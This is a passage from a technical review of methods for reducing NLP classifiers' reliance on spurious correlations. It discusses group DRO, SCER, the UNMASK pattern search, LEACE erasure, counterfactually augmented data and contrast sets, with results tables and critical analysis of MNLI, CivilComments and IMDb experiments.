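| Ordinary | 85.4 | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 80.9 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |
| Group DRO | 81.8 | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 81.1 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
| ReSample | 82.2 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 77.2 | 72.3 ± 0.8 |
| LISA | 82.7 | 73.7 ± 0.3 | 80.3 | 73.3 ± 1.0 |
| SCER | 81.7 | 74.0 ± 1.0 | 80.4 | 76.8 ± 0.5 |

SCER comes first on both datasets, but its leads of 0.3 and 0.8 points are no larger than the variation between runs. Park and colleagues also took many of the other methods' scores from earlier papers. On MNLI, the older results for group DRO, 77.7% and 78.0%, are higher than SCER's 76.8%. The ranking has changed more clearly on CivilComments, where group DRO now trails SCER, LISA and ReSample. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues, who found that plain balancing is enough on that dataset. Two other recent methods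 in the comparison, PDE and ElRep, did no better than ordinary training on MNLI.

Baseline worst-group accuracy on CivilComments after ordinary training also varies between studies, from 55.6% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments to 63.7% in the scores that Park and colleagues use. This eight-point range is about twice the difference between SCER and group DRO, so scores from different papers are weak evidence of which method is best. SCER's advantage was much clearer on artificial images of coloured digits, where its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 47.5% for the next best method. In that dataset, the digit's colour matched the label in 99% of the training data, a far stronger correlation than those in CivilComments.

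### What group labels buy

Every method in this section uses group labels to select a model, even if it trains without them. Researchers train many versions of a model, with different settings and lengths of training, and use the validation set to pick one. In all the studies above, they picked the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, which can't be computed without group labels.

When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 19.7 for JTT and 14.9 for group DRO. The drop was smallest, 10.4 points, for subsampling the groups. Using group labels in training helped much less than using them to select the model. Group DRO averaged 80.5% worst-group accuracy, only 4.3 points more than reweighting the classes, which needs no group labels in training.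 Liu and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, the conditions under which a network memorises its small groups.

Labeling a validation set takes fairly little work. JTT kept its worst-group accuracy on two image tasks when Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets to 119 and 993 examples. A script that looks for four words can label every example in MNLI, whereas CivilComments needed crowd workers to read the comments. In both cases, somebody first had to suspect that models might rely on the feature that defines the groups. Later sections describe how researchers build groups automatically from features discovered in the data, and how they reweight examples by their individual words.

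Another option is to infer the groups from the errors of an ordinary model. Park and colleagues combined SCER with an existing method of this kind on the coloured digits. The inferred groups matched the real ones in over 95% of cases, and average test accuracy reached 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO with inferred groups. But colour was easy to recover because the ordinary model relied on it so heavily. JTT also uses a first model's errors to find groups, and on MNLI only one in 45 of the examples selected this way came from the worst group.

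## Testing whether a model uses a correlation found in its data

Group-based methods require someone to specify which feature defines the groups. Tianlu Wang and colleagues' method finds suspicious words by comparing two datasets, but it misses artefacts that both datasets contain. Ravuru and Srivastava argue in *UNMASK* that shared artefacts are common because they often come from annotation practices that datasets have in common. For example, the crowd workers behind SNLI and MNLI both had to write a false sentence for each premise, so negation words correlate with the contradiction label in both datasets, and comparing the two would not flag those words.

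One method needs only a single dataset. A language model generates candidate surface patterns, statistical tests filter them, and edited examples show whether a trained classifier's predictions change when a pattern is removed. The patterns that pass then define groups for debiasing.

### Ten patterns from 625 candidates

Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 MNLI training pairs, divided equally among the three labels, and showed them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 without the labels. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, each with a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, the code for negation splits the hypothesis at spaces and returns true if any piece is one of 21 forms, such as "no", "never" or "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the pairs the pattern came from, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After the researchers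 removed duplicates, 172 patterns remained.

They then tested every pattern against every label, first on 70% of the pairs and again on the other 30%. For negation and contradiction, the strength of the link is

odds ratio = (contradictions with the pattern / contradictions without it) / (other pairs with the pattern / other pairs without it)

The reported figures are consistent with the pattern appearing in about 158 of 500 contradictions and 139 of 1,000 other pairs in the held-out part, which gives an odds ratio of (158/342) / (139/861) = 2.86. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the link is statistically significant in both parts. The researchers ranked the patterns that passed by a score that gives equal weight to the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern, and the share of matching examples that have the label. The top ten went on to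 the next stage.

### Removing a pattern and keeping the label

An odds ratio measures a correlation in the data, so it can't show whether a classifier uses that correlation. To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at pairs where the pattern points to the wrong label. If BERT relies on negation, for example, it should wrongly predict contradiction more often when a pair contains a negation word. For all ten patterns, both BERT and RoBERTa made the expected error more often when the pattern was present. But pairs with negation words may also differ from other pairs in other ways, so they also edited pairs to remove the pattern.

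For negation, GPT-4o rewrote contradictions that contained a listed word, changing as little as possible. An edit counted only if the code now returned false and Qwen3-32B, without seeing the original label, still judged the pair a contradiction. For each accepted edit, the researchers computed

shift = P(contradiction, edited pair) − P(contradiction, original pair)

A model counts as using a pattern if its probability falls by an average of more than three percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. For negation, BERT's probability fell by an average of 7.9 points, and RoBERTa also met both conditions. The code then sorts the training data into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a listed word. The researchers cut these groups to equal size, did the same for each pattern that met both conditions, and pooled the results.

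The table shows all ten patterns, with the number of original pairs whose edits entered the test.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | BERT's shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
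| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
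| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

### How much the shifts prove

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is sound, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The reported figures imply that the pattern matched only about six pairs in the held-out part, five of them contradictions, so its odds ratio of 10 is very uncertain. BERT's probability also fell by more for this pattern than for two patterns that count as used. The researchers calculate that a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. They still think that BERT ignores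 the pattern, but the test is too small to show this.

The number of pairs also complicates the comparison between the classifiers, because RoBERTa passed the test on every pattern with at least 93 pairs and failed it on every pattern with fewer. However, RoBERTa's average shifts on the three patterns that only BERT uses were also below three points. For "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, the shift was almost zero, so the two classifiers do seem to differ on that pattern.

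A clear fall in probability can have causes other than reliance on the pattern. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited MNLI pairs had kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one contradiction in ten became neutral, even a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction would fall by ten percentage points on average, more than BERT's did for negation. The original pairs also come from the training data, so BERT may be more confident about them than about any reworded version. The test doesn't include an equally large edit that leaves the pattern in place, which would be a good control. RoBERTa's probabilities shifted very little on the same edits for "no" and "none", which suggests that neither problem fully explains BERT's fall.

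The edits also change more than the pattern they target. The code counts even "the" as a shared word, so GPT-4o has to reword most of a typical hypothesis to leave at most two shared words. The shared-word pattern produced the largest shift. When several patterns occur together, GPT-4o removes them together, which exaggerates the effect of each one. In an example about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four patterns. The new hypothesis contains "cannot", but the code lists only "can't", so it counts the negation as gone. Missing negations in this way makes the measured effect of negation too small.

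Negation poses a further problem because it is a necessary feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the label while keeping such a feature fixed requires changing other words, and that the model's answer then depends on those words too. Here, GPT-4o must likewise change other words to remove the negation while keeping the label. BERT's probability may fall because the new wording is harder to classify, even if BERT used "not" correctly in the original.

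### Opinion words and insults

The same search on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb produced only lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent". Five patterns from SST-2 and eight from IMDb occurred often enough to test, and none counted as used. BERT's probability fell by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, explaining that opinion words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, whereas word overlap and negation are logically independent of the relation between two sentences.

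This explains why opinion words aren't spurious, but a good sentiment classifier ought to use "excellent", so it doesn't explain why removing such words has so little effect. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o had to keep the review positive, so the edited text still contained praise in other words. IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, which is long enough to include other opinions. BERT does depend on the eight IMDb patterns taken together, since its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when the researchers erased them from its vectors.

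The results on CivilComments also count against the explanation. One of the ten patterns is a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are as relevant to toxicity as "excellent" is to praise. Yet removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest shift of the ten. The test measures how much a classifier depends on particular wording, but someone who knows the task still has to judge whether that wording is relevant, as Eisenstein argued about word statistics.

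### Two tasks, two rankings

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to compare debiasing methods from the previous two sections. The bias-only model in their product of experts takes as input only which patterns are present. A second version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with worst-group accuracy for MNLI and CivilComments.

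| Training | MNLI, BERT | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1 | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 37.9 | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole network fine-tuned on balanced groups | 68.6 | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 71.3 | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product with group weights | 73.2 | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
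| SCER | 73.9 | 59.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |
| LEACE | 35.2 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |

The product with group weights raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered its accuracy on MNLI's matched data by at most 1.2 points. But ordinary BERT's accuracy on HANS was unusually low. Earlier studies reported 60% to 62% with ordinary training and often more than 65% with debiasing. Short training may be the reason, because five passes through MNLI in batches of 1,024 pairs are only about 1,900 updates, and accuracy on HANS tends to improve late in training. Results also varied widely between runs. In three runs with the plain product, BERT got 37%, 51% and 75% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, so the 1.2-point difference between the two products on HANS is weak evidence that either is better.

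On CivilComments, retraining the last layer worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points while average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with hand-labelled groups, so groups defined by code did at least as well. The code had no access to identity labels, but its patterns covered all eight identities except male and female.

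On MNLI, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new output layer only has to reduce the influence of identity mentions. In NLI, they argue, the shortcuts are syntactic patterns spread over three labels, which an output layer alone can't correct. This can't be the whole reason, because Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost nine points of worst-group accuracy on MNLI by retraining BERT's last layer. A limit on what an output layer can express also doesn't explain the drop, because retraining could have left the original layer unchanged and kept its accuracy of 62.1%.

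The choice of examples probably matters more. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out examples balanced across the same groups as the test, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava reused training examples and pooled groups from nine patterns. The fit was also unstable when Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original method more closely, with BERT's overall accuracy on MNLI at 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs.

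Differences in the labels can explain much of the reversal. On CivilComments, balancing the groups helps simply by making the new output layer predict "toxic" more often, but MNLI's labels are already balanced. HANS requires a classifier to work out who did what to whom, and the product can change how the whole network represents this. Fine-tuning the whole network on the balanced groups also raised MNLI worst-group accuracy, so the groups themselves were of some use.

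Reducing reliance on the patterns didn't guarantee better accuracy. Retraining the last layer reduced the average shift for BERT's verified patterns by 62% and the product reduced it by 52%, but the product did far better on MNLI.

RoBERTa starts 22 points ahead of BERT on HANS but 3.3 points behind on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the lead to stronger pretraining, which helps a model rely less on word overlap, and suggest that it also makes RoBERTa learn more of the link between identities and toxicity. Pretraining is a plausible reason for the lead on HANS, though RoBERTa also received more than twice as many training updates as BERT. Their explanation for CivilComments doesn't fit their own edits, because removing the patterns that name identities lowered the probability of toxicity about as much for BERT (43 to 52 points) as for RoBERTa (43 to 51 points). The gap on CivilComments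 is also small compared with the eight-point range that different studies report for ordinary BERT.

### Single-word statistics as a rival

A much simpler search would take the ten words with the highest PMI. On CivilComments, these are all insults, and none refers to an identity. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer with groups based on these words, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%. It rose to 68.2% when the words first had to pass the statistical tests, and to 71.8% with the patterns from the full search.

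The order reversed with product of experts, where the PMI words gave 69.3% and the patterns 66.0%. Compared with the average of three simpler searches, the patterns made BERT more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments that mention an identity and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, the two versions differed by less than half a point, and neither differed much from ordinary BERT. The patterns therefore mainly reduced false alarms but made BERT miss more abuse. Some moderators might want that trade-off, but it lowers worst-group accuracy because BERT's worst group consists of toxic comments.

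The comparison also gives little evidence on whether verification improves debiasing. One CivilComments pattern, a list of interjections, failed a stricter test on BERT in which GPT-4o removed only that pattern. Leaving it out raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining from 70.7% to 71.8%, but this gain is smaller than either standard deviation (2.8 and 1.9 points, respectively).

### Erasing a pattern from the vectors

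LEACE had the worst side effects, costing BERT about 15 points of accuracy on MNLI. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, set out to edit a network's vectors so that no linear classifier can detect a given property, such as whether a text contains a negation word. They proved that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same with and without the property. For a yes-or-no property, their edit amounts to

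edited vector = x − s(x) × d

Here d is the average of the vectors with the property minus the average of those without it. The score s(x) is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, each measured from its overall average. The score is on average exactly one higher for vectors with the property than for those without it, so subtracting s(x)d makes the two averages equal. LEACE chooses the weights that change the vectors as little as possible.

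Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, and their average is (3, 1) for pairs with negation and (1, 1) for the same number of pairs without it. Then d is (2, 0), and s(x) is half the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 2. A pair at (4, 5) moves to (2, 5), and every other pair also ends up with 2 as its first coordinate. If the first coordinate helped distinguish contradictions from entailments, that information is lost too.

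*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property. Erasing nine patterns thus removes at most nine of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. This can still greatly reduce performance if the task depends on those dimensions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) stresses that LEACE keeps the overall change small but doesn't guarantee that it will preserve performance on a different task.

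A model can sometimes keep most of its accuracy after a correlated feature is erased. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly shrank from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points.

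Gender is largely irrelevant to what a biography says about someone's job, whereas a model needs word overlap and negation to judge a pair of sentences. The HANS results fit this explanation, because a classifier that can no longer detect how well the words match has trouble recognising entailment. After erasure, BERT recognised only 72% of the entailed pairs and RoBERTa 59%, while every other method stayed above 97%.

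*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) varied how strongly gender correlated with profession in biographies, and language with toxicity in comments. LEACE removed more task information when the correlation was stronger. The paper's variant of LEACE erases the same direction but adjusts the rest of the vector to preserve its covariance with the task label. With strong correlations, it gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE. The paper also proved that retraining the output layer without a penalty on its weights removes this advantage, because both methods then lead to the same predictions.

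### Shortcuts that the search can miss

A line of code can describe word lists, lengths and overlap, but not topic, tone or style, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. Even simple patterns can be coded wrongly. The code for negation requires an exact match, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence and "not" before a comma.

The method is also weak at finding rare shortcuts, because GPT-4o looks for patterns that recur within a batch of 40 examples. The planted actors' names that misled the classifier in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment would have appeared in only about one review in every eight batches.

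Artefacts are also easy to find in MNLI. GPT-4o had probably seen published work on them during its training, so its success there doesn't show how well it would search an unfamiliar dataset. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed nine of the same ten patterns, but it may have seen that work too. The classifiers were BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which are small by current standards. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier work had documented their shortcuts. The whole MNLI search, including the edits, cost less than ten dollars, so cost is no obstacle to testing larger classifiers. The search for patterns doesn't need a classifier, and the researchers also ran it on human preference data of the kind used to train reward models.

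## Rewriting film reviews so that the label flips

Masking and erasure take information away from a model, but one can also add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to flip the label, then trained classifiers on both the originals and the rewrites. The edits in *UNMASK*, by contrast, keep the label and are used to test an already trained model.

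### Two versions of every review

The researchers excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers rewrote each one. They had to make the review fit the opposite label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. One reviewer had called a scene one of the worst in any sports film and given 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to 8. Other workers put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or wrote that a setting was "supposed to be" fantastic. The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and kept one per original. This left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

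Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data should help because it balances how often words that the workers leave unchanged appear with each label. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. Workers leave the word alone because it isn't what makes a review negative. Their rewrites add another 100 reviews with "horror", of which 70 are positive. In the combined data, the word occurs 100 times with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. The same holds for anything else that stays the same across a pair, so nobody has to identify the spurious correlations in advance.

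The table shows accuracy in per cent for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier over weighted word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
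| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

An SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones, and one trained on the edited reviews did little better than guessing on the originals. Editing reverses the correlations in the original reviews, so relying on "horror" pushes a classifier toward the wrong label. BERT's accuracy fell much less, possibly because of its pretraining. Training on both versions removed most of the problem, and words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer had large weights in the SVM.

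Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the passages that workers had changed and trained models on what remained of the original reviews. The remaining text is compatible with either label, yet the SVM still classified 57.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly and a recurrent network 60.2%. BERT classified 49.2% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

High accuracy on edited reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because the edits follow recognizable patterns. Workers often inserted stock words such as "great", "best" and "bad", and BERT could tell edits from originals 77.3% of the time. Reviews from other sources make a better test. Training BERT on 3,414 reviews that included both original and edited versions, instead of 3,414 originals, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. But edited reviews require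 more effort to obtain, since each edit takes a worker five minutes, while websites supply rated reviews for free.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used such edits to test models instead of training them. A contrast set consists of small variations on one test example, most of which change the correct answer. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original. NLP researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, in most cases ones they had built themselves. They did not look at any model's output while writing, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks.

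On IMDb, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. If both accuracies come from the same reviews, 77.8% is about the lowest possible consistency, so BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. When it failed, it mostly gave both versions the same label, as expected of a model that relies on text the edit left unchanged. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the edits were not simply harder.

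Other tasks showed larger drops. RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. A grammatical parser had to decide whether "with" belongs to the verb or the noun in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and in the same sentence ending "with great urgency". It got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. Good scores on a contrast set don't prove that a model has no shortcuts, because the set includes only a few of the possible edits.

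### No better than ordinary examples

Kaushik and colleagues also applied their method to NLI. Workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair to fit each of the other two labels, so every original gained four edits. The originals and edits together make about 8,300 training pairs. BERT trained on these correctly labeled 64.6% of test pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs and 54.3% after training on 500,000. On ordinary SNLI test pairs, however, BERT scored 73.5% after training on the set with edits and 77.8% after training on the ordinary set of the same size.

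Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the benefit extends to a dataset that nobody had edited. They trained RoBERTa models on the 8,300 pairs, on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested them on MNLI. Training on the edited data gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the ordinary data. On test pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which doesn't affect the label, training on the edited data gave worse results than even the 1,700 originals. On HANS, accuracy was below 3% for all the training sets.

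One possible reason is that the edited data is less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary sample, because each edit repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new example takes a crowd worker about as long as editing an old one. If so, they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. Their result concerns NLI and doesn't contradict the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, where an edited review often changes several opinion words at once.

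### Genuine features that nobody edited

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains a flaw in the argument from "horror". In one example, the premise describes a woman whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". To create a contradiction, a worker changes "eating" to "drinking", although changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. Because "two" is the same in both versions, the model learns to ignore numbers, just as it learns to ignore "horror".

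In the simplest form of their linear example, three numbers describe each text, two genuine and one spurious. Each number equals the label y (+1 or −1) times a fixed strength, plus random noise with variance 1. Let the genuine strengths be 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1, and the spurious strength be 1. Training uses least squares to find the weighted sum of the three numbers that comes closest to y. An edit moves a genuine number to its typical value for the other label by subtracting 2 × y × its strength, and leaves the spurious number unchanged.

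Without edits, each number's weight is its strength divided by 3. If the edits move both genuine numbers, each genuine number's weight is its strength divided by 2, and the spurious number's weight is zero. If the edits move only one number, of strength m, that number's weight is m/(1 + m²) and the other weights are zero. The last column of the table gives the model's error on new data in which the spurious number is pure noise. This error is the average squared difference between the model's score and the score of the ideal model, which uses only the two genuine numbers.

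| Training data | Weight, genuine (0.6) | Weight, genuine (0.8) | Weight, spurious | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| With edits of both genuine numbers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits of the weaker one only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| With edits of the stronger one only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 |

All three kinds of edit remove the spurious weight, but if the edits cover only the weaker genuine number, the model's error is higher than with ordinary training. When the edits cover a share a = m² of the genuine signal, the error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which exceeds the 1/6 of ordinary training if a is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at 0.767 because one step of their printed proof treats the two genuine parts as uncorrelated, although both follow the label and so correlate with each other. Including the missing term gives 1/2. Incomplete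 edits are therefore somewhat less dangerous than the paper states, but they can still do harm.

To see whether real models behave like this, Joshi and He sorted the edits to SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The first row is for training on 1,400 unedited pairs.

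| Training data | Test: word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words did best on the type of edit they were trained on and usually did worse than the unedited baseline on other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases generalized better, probably because that category includes many of the others. The harm also depends on the share of edits in the training data. With 7,000 pairs, a tenth of them edits, accuracy on negation was 77.3% both with and without insertions.

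Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Workers who had to produce a contradiction often negated the sentence, much as the original SNLI annotators had done. Because the edit itself inserts "not", the word isn't balanced across the labels. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was higher in the edits than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on unedited data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

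### More kinds of edits, or just more edits

If the problem is the features that editors leave unchanged, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they increased the number of edit types from one to six. Collecting more edits from the same source helped much less. Edited data gave higher accuracy than unedited SNLI data below about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy above that. Workers seem to keep making the same few kinds of change, while more ordinary examples keep introducing new genuine features. Edited data also helped less with a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%.

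This is a reason to relax the demand for minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews with larger and more varied changes. In some settings, these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than edits written by people. However, pairing a review with its rewrite cancels only the correlations between the label and the text that stays the same, so every incidental change could introduce a new spurious correlation.

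### Whether the text causes the label

An alternative to collecting edits is to specify the property that should not matter and penalise the model for using it. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a model counterfactually invariant to a property if changing only that property would not change its prediction. Texts that differ only in that property mostly don't exist, so the paper derives conditions that can be checked on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on how the data came about.

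A star rating is a cause of the text, because reviewers write to explain a verdict they have already reached. If the property is the film's genre, an invariant model should give positive reviews of horror films the same spread of scores as positive reviews of romances, and likewise for negative reviews. The overall spread can differ between genres. If horror films have worse ratings, a perfect classifier would score them lower on average, so requiring the same overall spread would force it to make mistakes.

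Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text is a cause of the label. Suppose a review's sentiment should not matter, but book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, so its scores should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall. Among reviews voted helpful, the distributions should differ, because the negative reviews had fewer generous voters and needed better writing to earn their votes. If the correlation comes from how the data was selected, rather than from a common cause like the type of product, the requirement that scores match within each label can apply here too.

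Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty on the distance between the two score distributions and fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews with that penalty. They tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the penalty matched the causal direction, predictions changed less under the swaps, and accuracy dropped less as the link between sentiment and label shifted. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model's accuracy fell below chance when the correlation reversed strongly. The wrong penalty could make a model more sensitive to the adjectives. This happened when they required equal scores overall from a model that predicted the product category, which is a cause of the text.

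MNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label causes the text there too. The penalty applied within each label clearly raised worst-group accuracy for groups defined by negation words, while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. The penalty applied across all labels together did not help. The within-label penalty still allows a model to use "not", because a perfect classifier satisfies it. Both penalties require someone to name and measure the property in advance, which label-flipping edits don't. They also compare whole distributions, so a model can satisfy them and still change its answer on individual texts.

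### Edits written by language models

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label, because a program that could write them would mostly have to be able to do the task already. Language models can now do many of these tasks. *COFFEQA* (2026) traces the move from human editors to trained generators and then to prompted models. Most of this work uses the edits to train small classifiers. According to the same paper, fine-tuning large language models on such edits has received little attention, though researchers have tried a related idea on the preference pairs used to train reward models.

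Early results favoured edits made by people. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech, using edits by people, ChatGPT and two smaller models. On hate speech datasets from other sources, human edits helped most and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. The smaller models often changed too little to flip the label. One of them altered a sentence about disliking female engineering teachers so that it mentioned managers, which left it just as sexist. The researchers assumed that every edit had flipped the label, as a fully automatic system would, so these failed edits entered the training data with the wrong labels.

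The obvious remedy is to check the edits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first looked for pairs of neighbouring words that predict an SNLI label. For instance, "nobody is" occurred in 1,784 hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of such examples to change the label, but left the hypotheses unchanged. As a result, "nobody is" occurred equally often with two different labels, and the edits could not add new negations to the hypotheses. Two language models judged each edit, and only those that both accepted went into the data.

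Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small model (a compact relative of BERT) that had already been trained on SNLI and fine-tuned it on 14,631 such pairs of original and edited examples. For a second version, Jaimes mixed these pairs with an equal number of random SNLI examples, drawn again for each pass through the data. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Contrast set accuracy | Consistency |
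|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned on originals and edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, mixed with random SNLI examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

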